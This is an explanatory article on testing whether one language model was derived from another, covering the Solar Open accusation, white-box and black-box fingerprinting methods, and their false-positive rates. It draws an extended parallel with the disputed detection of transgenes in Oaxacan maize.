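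The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A network with random weights spreads its probability roughly evenly over Solar Open's 196,608 tokens, so its loss should start near ln(196,608), or about 12.2. A model that inherits trained weights normally starts far lower.

A new tokenizer complicates this check, because a model that combined GLM's layers with fresh embeddings would also have predicted badly at first. But if Upstage had built the model that way, it would have recovered quickly, since the inherited layers would still have held most of what GLM had learned. So a slow, steady rise in exam scores fits a random start much better than inherited layers.

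Outsiders can also check whether the claimed training run was feasible. The *Solar Open Technical Report* describes about 19.7 trillion tokens of pretraining, 12 billion weights active for each token, and 480 Nvidia B200 chips. The run needed about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. Over 90 days, each chip would have had to perform about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a sixth of its rated speed. Upstage therefore had enough computing power to train the model from scratch, though that doesn't prove that it did.

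Such records come from the accused, and logs are easy to edit. Checkpoints are much harder to fake because other people can run them. An auditor could confirm that each checkpoint produces the loss in the log and that successive checkpoints have similar weights. As with Pangu, the most useful step would be to compare the earliest checkpoints with the alleged parent. News reports describe Kim presenting the records and taking questions, but they don't mention outsiders running these checks. KoreaTechDesk reported that the ministry planned another round of verification.

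Even so, Upstage's account is far better supported than the accusation. The company's records are consistent with training from scratch, and the only published evidence against that was a similarity score that unrelated models also get.

### What a sound control group needs

Ko had no baseline for his score. One unrelated model, Phi, was enough to show that the score could arise without descent. But measuring a false positive rate requires many models of known origin, and a tester can easily get those origins wrong.

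Bin Adil and Aamir built LineageBench for their tool, modelDNA. The benchmark takes the parentage of its models from developers' documentation rather than Hugging Face's parent-model field, because one purpose of the tool is to check that field. It has 15 suspect models from six families and eight candidate parents. The tool ranked the true parent first for all 13 suspects that count towards the score.

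A model's name does not reliably show whether it inherited weights. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training Llama 3.1-8B on the outputs of its larger model R1. The model is therefore both distilled from R1 and descended from Llama, though its name sounds like that of a model with no inherited weights. A benchmark that listed it as unrelated to Llama would count a correct match as a false positive.

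The unrelated models should also resemble the source in everything except their weights. LineageBench's 107 unrelated pairs combine models from different families, and some are easy to classify. When two models have different dimensions, modelDNA cannot compare their weights position by position, so it fills in the average score for unrelated pairs. This pushes the result towards "unrelated" whatever the other comparisons show.

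In a separate test, Bin Adil and Aamir checked for false positives on artificially generated, unrelated models of the same architecture and found none. They call that test a floor. Real models are a harder check because their developers may have used similar data and training recipes. Real, unrelated models with Llama 2's architecture exist, but far fewer have the dimensions of a 100-billion-weight mixture of experts. The Stanford tests need no control models, so they are especially useful for Solar Open.

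A tester should also be able to withhold judgement. ModelDNA combines four kinds of evidence into a probability and reports a match only at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it labels the evidence suggestive but unresolved. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66, so at least one unrelated pair fell in the unresolved range. A tool limited to yes or no might have wrongly reported that pair as a match. For a quantized copy in a format it couldn't fully read, ModelDNA ranked the right parent first but gave no verdict.

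Its "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, which Upstage openly built from Mistral-7B, is less satisfactory. The tool did report that the numbers of layers differed, but a reader could easily take "no match" to mean that SOLAR-10.7B was not derived from Mistral-7B. "Not enough evidence" would have been more accurate.

One of modelDNA's four signals is the cosine similarity of short lists of weights, including normalization scales, which is almost the same measure Ko used. Unlike Ko, modelDNA reports each score beside the range measured for unrelated pairs, because a cosine of 0.97 is unremarkable if most unrelated models score about the same.

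### REEF and the choice of inputs

Subtracting the mean removed the similarity between Solar Open and GLM, but it doesn't always bring the score of unrelated models down to zero. REEF, one of the methods that Sionic AI recommended, shows why. It gives the same texts to both models and records their activations at a chosen layer. For each model, it subtracts the average activation and then builds a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of texts. The score is the cosine similarity of the two tables.

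REEF compares tables of similarities between texts rather than individual channels, so it works on models of different widths and is unaffected by reordering the channels. But unrelated models may produce similar tables. If both have learned to tell praise from complaint, both will place two hostile film reviews closer to each other than to a glowing one.

The scores therefore depend on the texts. *SELF* includes an experiment that compared Llama 2 with seven unrelated models, using 200 texts from each of five datasets:

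| Dataset | Lowest REEF score | Highest REEF score |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| ConfAIde (privacy) | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| ToxiGen (toxic and harmless statements) | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.59 | 0.68 |

The models were the same in every row. An accuser who tried all five datasets could make an unrelated model look nearly three times as similar by reporting only the last instead of only the first. The high scores probably come from texts that fall into obvious groups, which any competent model will separate.

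*SELF* slightly overstates the problem by treating this variation as nearly fatal to REEF. Published REEF scores for descendants of Llama 2 are 0.93 or higher, well above 0.68. But the experiment did not include descendants on the film reviews, so it doesn't show how wide the gap would be on those texts. A tester who uses REEF should choose the texts before seeing any results and run the control models on the same texts.

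*SELF* proposes an alternative test that avoids choosing texts by using none. It multiplies the query and key matrices in each of a model's first eight layers, takes the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues of each product, and adds up the differences between the two models. A distance below 24 counts as a match. Llemma's distance from Llama 2 was 12.7, while the closest unrelated model, Mistral-7B, was at 34.5.

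On LeaFBench, this test identified 98% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 89% for HuRef and 63% for REEF. The cutoff of 24 is less reliable than these results make it look, because the researchers chose it partly for giving the highest accuracy on the same benchmark. One heavily pruned descendant of Llama 2 had a distance of 23.3, just below the cutoff for a match.

### Choosing a parent and deciding whether there is one

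In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Zhenyu Xu and Victor Sheng traced 76 descendants to six model families without error. Their fingerprint is based on how a model internally represents requests it should refuse. They give the model thousands of harmful and harmless requests, average its activations for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction inside the network, which they average over the middle 90% of layers and compare between models.

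As in the same study's trial of HuRef, every model's parent was among the six candidates, so guessing would have been right about one time in six. The candidates ranged from 2 billion to 70 billion weights and differed greatly in design. The descendants were quantized copies, fine-tunes, merges and models with small add-on matrices, which normally keep their parent's dimensions, so in most cases the configuration file alone would have pointed to the right family.

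Ko had raised the harder question of whether Solar Open had a parent at all. A procedure that always returns a best match has a 100% false positive rate on that question, however accurately it matches real descendants to their parents.

To allow the answer "none of these", the tester needs a cutoff that limits false matches across all the candidates together. Suppose an unrelated model has a 1% chance of passing the cutoff for any one candidate. If the comparisons are independent, its chance of matching at least one of six candidates is about 6%. Against the 37 base models in modelDNA's reference database, it would be about 31%. Adding candidates makes the list more likely to include the true parent, but it also raises the chance of a false accusation.

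Xu and Sheng propose a cutoff of 0.2 and report that it rejected all eight unrelated models they tested. However, they chose the cutoff after seeing those same models' scores. The highest score was 0.03, far below the cutoff, but the cutoff still needs to be tested on models that were not used to choose it.

Picking out the family closest to a pruned model may be much easier than showing that the model belongs to it. None of the 76 descendants was pruned, but the study compared one pruned version of Llama 3.1-8B with other descendants of the same model. It scored between 0.29 and 0.34, not far above the cutoff. On the compressed fingerprints that Xu and Sheng used to identify the 76 models, it scored only 0.08 to 0.16, while an unrelated pair, Llama 2 and IBM's Granite, scored 0.125. The pruned model's own family might still score highest of the six, but a score that an unrelated pair can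 match doesn't show that the model belongs to that family.

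## Transgenic maize in Oaxaca: how a dispute over hidden descent was argued

The argument over whether Solar Open was derived from an undisclosed model lasted a few days. Biologists have spent more than twenty years on a similar question: whether maize in the mountains of Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, had inherited genes from genetically modified (GM) varieties that Mexico did not allow farmers to plant. Researchers tested the same district several times with different methods and got conflicting answers.

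The dispute concerned maize landraces, traditional varieties that farmers maintain by saving seed from their harvest and swapping it with neighbours. A transgene is a gene that engineers have inserted into a plant's DNA, for instance to make it resist insects. Mexico stopped authorizing the planting of genetically modified (GM) maize in 1998 but kept importing millions of tons of maize a year from the United States, where about a quarter of the crop was GM by 2000. The imported kernels could still sprout, and some farmers planted them. Maize pollen travels on the wind, so a GM plant could pollinate a landrace growing nearby and pass its transgene to the seeds.

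Most of the tests looked for two short DNA sequences that engineers use in many GM crops. The 35S promoter, taken from cauliflower mosaic virus, switches an inserted gene on, and the NOS terminator, taken from a soil bacterium, marks where the gene ends. Every commercial GM maize of the time had at least one of them. The standard test, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), copies a chosen sequence until there is enough to see as a band on a gel. PCR can find one GM seed ground up with thousands of others, but a trace of stray DNA in the laboratory can also give a positive result.

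### Two claims in one paper

*Transgenic DNA Introgressed into Traditional Maize Landraces in Oaxaca, Mexico* (Quist and Chapela, 2001) reports tests on six landrace ears from the 2000 harvest. Four contained the 35S sequence. The bands were weak, which suggested that only a few kernels on each ear carried it. Two of the ears also had the NOS sequence, and one had a gene for an insecticidal protein. Grain from a government food store gave a strong band. Maize from Peru and seeds collected in Oaxaca in 1971, before GM crops existed, gave none. These two negative controls are evidence against heavy laboratory contamination, but they could not rule out an occasional stray fragment.

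The paper's second claim was about where the transgenes sat in the landraces' DNA. Quist and Chapela used inverse PCR, which copies the unknown DNA on either side of a known sequence, and read eight fragments. Two resembled DNA from a commercial GM maize, while others resembled ordinary maize DNA or no sequence on record. They concluded that transgenes had entered the landraces' DNA at many different places, and that some had apparently been broken up and rearranged in the process.

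The second claim was much more surprising. A transgene can reach a field in a bag of imported grain, but nobody had seen transgenes break up and scatter like this. In April 2002, *Nature*, which had published the paper, printed two critiques, one by Matthew Metz and Johannes Fütterer and the other, *Maize transgene results in Mexico are artefacts*, by Kaplinsky, Braun, Lisch and colleagues (2002). Both argued that Quist and Chapela had mistaken artefacts of inverse PCR for real insertion sites. Neither mainly disputed the first claim. Kaplinsky's group wrote that "transgenic corn may be being grown illegally in Mexico", as Scientific American's *Journal Retracts Support for Claims of Invasive GM Corn* reported.

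Quist and Chapela admitted some of the errors but stood by their detection of transgenic DNA, according to Science News' *Journal disowns transgene report*. They supported it with a second kind of test, in which a labelled probe binds directly to matching DNA without any copying. *Nature* did not retract the paper, but it printed a note saying that the evidence was "not sufficient to justify the publication of the original paper", as quoted in *Mexican maize madness* by the campaign group GMWatch. The note did not separate the two claims, although *No transgene found in Mexican Maize* (Marris, 2005) reported that few experts doubted that some transgenes had reached Mexican maize.

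The first claim was therefore better supported than the paper's reputation suggested. But six ears could show only that transgenes were present, not how common they were.

### A survey that found nothing

*Absence of detectable transgenes in local landraces of maize in Oaxaca, Mexico* (Ortiz-García, Ezcurra and colleagues, 2005) reports a new survey of the same district, carried out in 2003 and 2004. The researchers collected 153,746 seeds from 870 plants in 18 localities. Two commercial laboratories, Genetic ID and GeneScan, ground the seeds in batches, tested the flour for both markers, and found neither in any batch.

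The meaning of that result depends on how likely the survey was to miss transgenes that were there. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all seeds carry one. A randomly chosen seed lacks it with probability 1 − p, and *N* independently chosen seeds all lack it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability of finding at least one transgenic seed is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If one seed in 5,000 is transgenic, *p* is 0.0002. With 24,000 seeds, the detection probability is 1 − 0.9998²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99.

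After a negative result, the formula also gives an upper limit on the frequency, which is the value that would have had only a 5% chance of going undetected. When *p* is small, this limit is about 3/N. Ortiz-García and colleagues tested 103,620 seeds in 2004, so their limit was about three seeds in 100,000.

Because seeds from one ear are not independent, the researchers repeated the calculation with each plant as a single observation. On that basis, up to 0.43% of ears in 2004 could have had at least one transgenic seed. They expected the true limit for seeds to lie between the two figures, probably near 0.01%.

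The survey had covered part of one of Oaxaca's 30 districts, and the paper warned against extending its results to other regions. An Ohio State University press release made broader claims. It was titled *Genetically modified maize not found in southern Mexico* and quoted Allison Snow, one of the researchers, as saying that GM maize was "very unlikely to be growing in Oaxaca".

### How much an ear of maize counts

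Cleveland, Soleri and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting (trans)gene flow to landraces in centers of crop origin*, objected that the survey had taken too many seeds from too few plants. All the seeds on an ear have the same mother, so testing the hundredth adds little to what the first ninety-nine have shown. They replaced the number of seeds with an effective number:

Nₑ = n / [(n − 1)/4P + 1]

Here *n* is the number of seeds and *P* is the number of mother plants. The survey tested 6,100 seeds from 52 plants in Ixtlán in 2004. The formula gives an effective number of 6,100 / (6,099/208 + 1), or about 201 seeds. Testing more seeds from the same plants would hardly have helped, because the effective number can never exceed four times the number of mother plants.

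The 16 localities sampled that year had effective sample sizes between 82 and 311. Samples of that size could have missed transgenes present in a locality at frequencies of about 1% to 4%. Even a frequency of 1% would mean more than 5 million transgenic plants across the wider region.

In *Reply to Cleveland et al.* (2005), Ortiz-García and colleagues accepted the correction for shared mothers but objected to judging each locality alone. If transgenes were equally common everywhere, the survey would have had to miss them 16 times. They multiplied the 16 probabilities to get an overall limit, then calculated a more cautious one with Fisher's method, which the Stanford tests also use to combine results.

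| What counts as one observation | Upper limit, multiplying the probabilities | Upper limit, Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|
| Each seed | 0.003% | 0.022% |
| Effective number of seeds | 0.10% | 0.78% |
| Each mother plant | 0.39% | 2.97% |

The same negative results thus support limits that differ almost a thousandfold. Ortiz-García and colleagues offered Fisher's method in case the localities were not independent, but the method assumes independent results, so it is an odd choice. Both columns also assume that transgenes were equally common in every locality, an assumption that later turned out to matter more.

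The two groups agreed on several points. Cleveland and colleagues accepted that transgene frequencies in the sampled localities were probably no higher than 1–4%. Ortiz-García and colleagues wrote that nobody can prove that a region has no transgenes. A negative survey in 2003 could not refute a positive result from 2000, because the transgenes might have died out in between. During that time, the government had advised farmers not to plant imported grain.

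### Ten localities, then three

In 2009 a third group, Piñeyro-Nelson, van Heerwaarden and colleagues, published *Transgenes in Mexican maize*, with results from samples collected between 2001 and 2004. They began with ears from 23 localities, most in the same mountains, and divided the seeds from each ear between two laboratories, which worked separately on coded samples. In the first round, both laboratories found the 35S sequence in at least one seedling from each of ten localities.

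The first round had used up the plant material, so the laboratories grew new seedlings from the same ears. This time they counted a seedling as positive only after repeated PCR tests on independently extracted DNA. Of 1,867 seedlings, 21 met this standard, and they came from three localities.

Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues report that isolated PCR tests gave false positives. Repeating the test on the same extract would not have been enough, because any stray DNA would still be there. But the stricter rule may also have removed some true positives, because the second round used different seedlings. An ear with only a few transgenic kernels could easily have supplied one to the first round and none to the second.

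The group then tested ten of the positive seedlings with a Southern blot, which sorts DNA fragments by size and finds the target with a labelled probe. Unlike PCR, it doesn't copy the DNA, so it needs much more of it and is less likely to respond to a stray trace. Eight of the ten seedlings tested positive. In the group's experience, the Southern blot sometimes missed real transgenes but never gave a false positive.

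Samples from nine localities in 2002 all tested negative, but the group had not confirmed transgenes in any of those localities the year before. In 2004 the researchers returned to two localities where they had confirmed transgenes in 2001 and sampled 30 fields in each, taking 300 leaves per field. They found the 35S sequence in 3 fields in Santiago Xiacui and 8 in Santa María Jaltianguis. The 2004 evidence is weaker than the 2001 evidence because it comes from one laboratory and relies on two PCR reactions for each positive batch.

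Ortiz-García and colleagues had also sampled those two localities, six fields in the first and seven in the second, and found no transgenes. The two results conflict less than they seem to. If 3 in 30 and 8 in 30 are typical rates of positive fields in the two localities, the chance that all 13 sampled fields would be negative is 0.9⁶ × 0.733⁷, or about 6%. Their survey also took only about four to nine plants per field, so it could have missed transgenes in a positive field.

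Snow, who had helped carry out the negative survey, accepted the new findings. In *Unwanted Transgenes Re-Discovered in Oaxacan Maize* (Snow, 2009), she wrote that transgenes had entered Oaxaca's landraces and that their patchy distribution could explain why her team had found none.

### A threshold made for flour

Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues also sent leaves from their ten positive seedlings to Genetic ID, one of the two laboratories in the negative survey. The lab initially scored nine as negative, although its own gels showed clear bands for all ten.

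Genetic ID had set its criteria for flour from bulked seed, where a faint band may mean one GM seed among thousands. A leaf comes from a single plant, which should carry any inherited transgene in every cell, so the laboratory judged the bands too faint to be real. When it learned that each sample came from one plant, it began to report such results as "detected" without giving a percentage.

The researchers had also sent Genetic ID disguised samples of known GM maize. The company found one GM seed in 1,000 and identified a leaf from one commercial variety, but it reported leaves from two other GM plants as negative. These results cast doubt on its leaf tests, but they don't show that the company missed anything in the 2003 and 2004 surveys, which used ground seed.

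Two of the company's executives, Bernd Schoel and John Fagan, replied in *Insufficient evidence for the discovery of transgenes in Mexican landraces* (2009). They argued that faint bands from single plants were more likely to come from contamination in the researchers' laboratory. They also denied that one of the disguised samples, a control, was a leaf of the commercial variety NK603, as the researchers said, so the two sides disagreed about the correct result for that sample.

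One of the researchers' own results gives some support to the contamination argument. A more precise form of PCR measured the 35S content of one positive leaf at 0.60%, whereas a plant with one GM parent should have about 50%. Contamination could explain such a low figure, but so could a slightly altered 35S sequence that the test copied badly. The same leaf also tested positive on the Southern blot, which is hard to explain by a trace of stray DNA.

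Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues gave a better answer in *Resolution of the Mexican transgene detection controversy* (2009) by showing that results from their two laboratories agreed. Positive seedlings tended to come from the same ears in both laboratories, although neither knew which samples were which. They calculated that separate accidents would produce this pattern less than once in 1,000 times. They also tested 347 seedlings for an insecticidal protein, using a test that stray DNA cannot turn positive, and 33 were positive. Twenty of those came from ears that had already tested positive for 35S. The other 13 may be transgenic plants that PCR had missed or false positives.

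Genetic ID kept the details of its method secret as intellectual property, so outside scientists could not learn why it had missed the two GM leaves. The researchers suspected that the company had tuned its tests to the fairly uniform maize grown in the United States, and that the tests were less reliable on Mexican landraces because their DNA is far more varied.

### When transgenes cluster

Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues attributed the conflicting surveys more to clustering than to laboratory errors. Farmers bring in transgenes one bag of seed at a time, so a few fields may have many transgenic plants while most have none.

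A survey is much more likely to miss transgenic seeds if they are concentrated in a few fields. Suppose again that one seed in 5,000 is transgenic and that a survey tests 24,000 seeds, 1,000 from each of 24 fields. If the transgenic seeds are spread evenly, the survey has a 99% chance of finding one. Now suppose that they all come from 1% of fields, where 2% of seeds are transgenic. The overall frequency is still one in 5,000, and 1,000 seeds from an affected field would almost certainly include a transgenic one. But the chance that the survey includes an affected field is only 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21%.

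Taking 100 seeds from each of 240 fields would raise the detection probability to about 88% without increasing the number of seeds tested in total. Testing more seeds from the same fields would not help.

The real pattern probably lies between an even spread and this extreme. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues estimated it by simulating 1,000 villages in which farmers occasionally planted GM seed, neighbouring fields exchanged pollen, and farmers sometimes replaced their seed with someone else's. They then calculated how often each real survey would have found a transgene at an average frequency of 0.0002. The "few fathers" columns allow for seeds on one ear sharing fathers as well as a mother, because most maize pollen lands near the plant that shed it.

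| Survey | Even spread, many fathers | Even spread, few fathers | Clustered, many fathers | Clustered, few fathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues, 2001 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues, 2002 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Ortiz-García and colleagues, 2003 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Ortiz-García and colleagues, 2004 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

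The simple formula gave the 2003 survey a detection probability of about 1.00. Accounting for shared parents alone barely changed that, but accounting for clustering as well reduced it to 0.65, meaning the survey would miss the transgenes about one time in three.

The simulation makes the negative result less surprising but does not fully explain it. With clustering and few fathers, the chance of missing transgenes in both 2003 and 2004 would be 0.35 × 0.08, or about 3%, if the two years were independent. The team mostly returned to the same localities, so the years were not quite independent and the true chance was probably higher. The table also depends on a guess at the average frequency, and rarer transgenes would have been easier to miss.

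### Three laboratories, one set of samples

Later studies covered areas beyond the original district. In *Dispersal of Transgenes through Maize Seed Systems in Mexico* (2009), George Dyer and colleagues tested seed collected across the country in 2002 for two transgenic proteins. About 5% of the seed lots were positive, mostly in the southeast. Because these tests detected proteins rather than DNA, the objections to PCR did not apply to them.

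*Transgene flow in Mexican maize revisited* (Agapito-Tenfen, Lopez and colleagues, 2017) compared two Oaxacan communities. Farmers in the first swapped seed freely and sometimes planted grain from shops. The second was isolated and had banned seed from outside. The researchers took samples from 20 farmers in each community and 13 from shops and markets, then sent portions of all 53 samples to laboratories in Norway, Switzerland and Lebanon, which followed the same procedure.

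The laboratories disagreed. Nineteen samples gave a signal for at least one marker in at least one laboratory, but only two gave a signal for 35S in all three. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, because each laboratory received a different portion of flour and the amounts of transgenic DNA were tiny. If portions contain one copy of the target on average, about 37% of them will contain none.

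To settle the doubtful cases, each laboratory that had seen a signal repeated its test ten times. The researchers called a sample "likely positive" if at least half of the repeats in one laboratory gave a signal. Six samples met this threshold, all connected with the first community.

The researchers adopted this rule after seeing the inconsistent results, and they acknowledged that no guidelines existed for choosing the cutoff. All ten repeats used the same DNA extract, so they could not detect contamination that had entered during extraction. The laboratories that had found nothing did not repeat their tests, so the procedure could remove false positives but not find transgenes those laboratories had missed.

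The six positives are also weak evidence about landraces. Only one was a known landrace, and it came from a market. Two came from shops, and three from farmers in a seed-sharing network that had used shop grain. The study is better evidence of how transgenes enter a community than of how far they have spread in its traditional maize.

Ayala-Angulo, González and colleagues (2023), in *Local and Regional Dynamics of Native Maize Seed Lot Use*, used a much larger collection, from 906 farmers in three states in 2017 and 2018. They report transgenes in 7% of the samples from Oaxaca, 13% from Chiapas and 2% from Mexico City. The positives again clustered by region. The regions of Oaxaca with an above-average share included the Sierra Norte, which contains the district where Quist and Chapela had worked.

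Few of these samples matched a specific commercial GM variety. The researchers suggest that some of the transgenes came from varieties that were not on the market. Some signals for the general markers may also have been false.

Together, the surveys are good evidence that transgenes have been present in Oaxacan maize at low and uneven frequencies. None of them tested Quist and Chapela's other claim, that transgenes had broken up and scattered through the landraces' DNA.

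### Searching for descendants of a model

A safety auditor who wants to find every deployed descendant of a flawed model faces a similar sampling problem. Companies often run many products on one underlying model, so descendants will cluster among a few providers. Suppose 2% of providers use a descendant, and use it in everything they sell. Testing 500 products from 20 providers would have only a 33% chance of finding one, even with a perfect test. Testing one product from each of 500 providers would almost certainly find one. Twenty-five products from one provider may amount to a single observation, as neighbouring layers did in the Pangu dispute and as fine-tunes of one model do in a control group.

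An auditor who finds no descendants can still report an upper limit on the share of providers using one, but the limit has to allow for the test's power. If the test detects a share *w* of true descendants, the limit for a sample of *N* independent providers is about 3/(*Nw*) instead of 3/*N*. With 300 providers and a power of 90%, the limit would be about 1.1%. If the power were only 40%, because most descendants had been heavily retrained, it would be 2.5%. Either figure applies only to the kind of providers sampled and to the time of the survey.

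A tester who sets a threshold on light fine-tunes may wrongly clear a pruned or upcycled model, a mistake much like Genetic ID's with the leaves. Disguised controls are a good way to catch this. Someone other than the tester could include a few known descendants of the same type as the suspect under false names, along with some unrelated models. Both sides should agree beforehand on what the controls are, which would have avoided the argument over the NK603 leaf.

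The 35S sequence shows that a plant has a transgene but not which company made it, and a matching tokenizer is similarly unspecific. A tokenizer match is useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but accusing a particular company requires a test specific to its model.

Failing to find descendants elsewhere does little to undermine an earlier positive result. The best check is to test the same model again, much as Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues returned to two localities that had tested positive. They recommend sampling leaves rather than seeds, because one leaf can supply several tests, whereas testing a seed destroys it. The equivalent for a model is to keep the exact files. If the model is available only online, the equivalent is to keep a dated record of its replies, because the provider can replace the model without changing the product's name.

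The comparison with maize does not hold when both sets of weights are available. A PCR test for 35S looks for a sequence of about 200 letters in a genome of more than a billion, and it can miss the sequence if the portion of flour tested happens to contain no copy. A white-box test can read every weight in both models. Two laboratories that run the same program on the same files should get practically the same answer, and one file cannot contaminate another. If the laboratories disagree, they can check whether their files are identical and then compare their calculations line by line. The Norwegian, Swiss and Lebanese laboratories could not do that, because each had used up a different portion of flour.

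## Testing a model that can only be queried, by comparison with control models

Most companies sell access to their models without releasing the weights, as Cursor does with Composer 2, so an outsider can run only black-box tests. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes these tests as less reliable than white-box tests, because a model's replies are more random and less stable than its weights.

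The Stanford team's shuffled copies don't help when a model can only be queried, because they all give the same answers. Someone who knows the order of the source's training data can still calculate exact p-values, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) shows, but anyone else needs control models.

### Counting matching words

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) builds on the observation that fine-tuning usually leaves many of a model's word choices unchanged. The tester collects incomplete sentences of five to twenty words that could continue in many ways, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". A prompt like "To be or not to" would be useless because nearly every model adds "be".

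The tester gives the same prompts to the source, the suspect and the control models, and keeps only the first token of each reply. Two models' similarity is the share of prompts on which their first tokens match. No fixed share proves descent, because the first tokens of unrelated models often match too. The tester therefore checks whether the suspect is more similar to the source than to any of the controls.

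A z-test checks whether each difference could be due to the choice of prompts:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

Here p₁ is the suspect's agreement with the source, p₂ its agreement with a control, *p* the average of the two, and *T* the number of prompts. In this invented example, the suspect matched the source on 520 of 1,000 prompts:

| Control model | Matches with the suspect | z | P-value | Limit for the p-value |
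|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 3.13 | 0.0009 | 0.05 |
| B | 430 | 4.03 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |
| C | 380 | 6.29 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.017 |

The limits come from the Holm–Bonferroni method, which corrects for running several tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on. All three p-values are within their limits, so the tester calls the suspect a descendant.

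The correction matters less here than usual because the source has to beat every control, so adding controls makes a false match less likely. Each added candidate source, however, is another chance of a false match. When there are several candidates, the tester picks the one closest to the suspect and requires it to beat all the other candidates and the controls.

These p-values do not limit the rate of false accusations. A small p-value shows that the suspect agrees more with the source than with the control, but not that descent is the reason. Some model is always closest to the suspect, and with enough prompts even a trivial lead becomes statistically significant. If control A had matched on 500 prompts instead of 450, the p-value would be 0.19, and the tester would report no match. With 10,000 prompts and the same rates of agreement, the p-value would fall to 0.002.

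Nikolić and colleagues saw this happen. Their first benchmark has 100 fine-tunes of ten popular models with 1 to 4 billion weights. The second has 531 models with fewer than a billion weights, including 383 with a known parent among 57 base models. Precision is the share of the tester's positive answers that were right:

| Prompts | Precision, first benchmark | Power, first benchmark | Precision, second benchmark | Power, second benchmark |
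|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts let the tester find more descendants, but also more resemblances unrelated to descent. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and power was 80–90%.

The precision figures are slightly inflated because descendants were common in both benchmarks. In the first benchmark, as in Xu and Sheng's study, every suspect's true parent was among the candidates, so the tester could not have wrongly accused anyone who had built an independent model.

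### Which controls to use

Precision depended heavily on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second. The second benchmark includes models specialized in medicine or programming, and the outputs of two unrelated programming models will match each other more than either's match those of a general model. A fair test of a programming model therefore needs other programming models as controls.

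Shared training data is harder to control for. OpenAI's GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 Medium are separate models of different sizes, yet they chose the same token on 64% of prompts, compared with an average of 33% for base models in that benchmark.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured the effect of data more directly. They gave 32 models 250 factual prompts and listed the 20 tokens each model ranked highest. Their score divides the number of tokens two lists share by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22. Three pairs of fine-tunes and their base models averaged 0.39, but three pairs trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48.

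Shared vocabulary explained part of the difference, and once this was corrected for, the last two averages were 0.33 and 0.35. The three fine-tunes were also heavily altered reasoning models. Qwen2.5-32B and its official chat version scored 0.81, far above any pair that shared only data. So a model that only shares training data with another is unlikely to be mistaken for a light fine-tune of it, but can easily be mistaken for a more heavily retrained descendant.

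The ideal control is therefore a model that somebody else trained on the source model's training data. Few developers publish their data, so often the only models trained on it are the developer's own. A tester who has no control trained on that data should say that the result cannot distinguish descent from shared training data.

Wu and colleagues also tried to find the parents of five reasoning models that DeepSeek had built from published base models. The true base was among the top two of 33 candidates every time but came first only once. When they removed the true base from the list, another model from the same developer took first place in all five cases. Comparing replies can therefore narrow the search to a group of related models without identifying the parent.

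### Choosing questions the source gets wrong

Llama3-V's mistakes on the bamboo slips were persuasive because an unrelated model would seldom have made the same ones. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) turn that idea into a general test in *Stemma*. They look for multiple-choice questions that the source reliably gets wrong in an unusual way, then check whether the suspect gives the same wrong answers.

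Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from the MMLU exam and asks the source each one four times, moving the options so that every answer appears once under each letter. This exposes models that favour the letter A. A question stays in the pool if the source picks the same wrong answer in at least three of the four orders and, on average, prefers it to the alternatives. An unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, must also choose that answer no more than once in four. It then keeps the 40 questions on which the source's preference is strongest and the unrelated model agrees least.

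The suspect answers those 40 questions in all four orders, and its score is the share of the 160 replies that match the source's wrong answers. The tester needs the source's token probabilities to choose the questions, and can compute them when the source's weights are public. The tester needs only text from the suspect.

Selected questions distinguished the descendant from an unrelated model much better than random ones did. On 40 random questions, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as Qwen2.5-7B 32 times, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B gave the same answer as Qwen2.5-7B 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10.

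Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models in seven groups of relatives. They also ran several older methods, including Model Provenance Testing. The table gives the share of related pairs that each method detected at a false positive rate of 1%:

| How the models received the prompts | Stemma | Model Provenance Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Each model in its recommended format | 87.8% | 19.4% |
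| Every model as plain text | 89.8% | 81.6% |
| Varied instructions, retrieved text and sampling settings | 93.5% | 22.6% |

The older test did badly in the first row because of formatting. A base model receives plain text and continues it. A chat model receives the same text wrapped in markers, often after a default instruction, and tends to answer it instead. The first word of the reply then depends more on the format than on the model's origin. Multiple-choice answers can still be compared across the two formats because both lead to the same four options.

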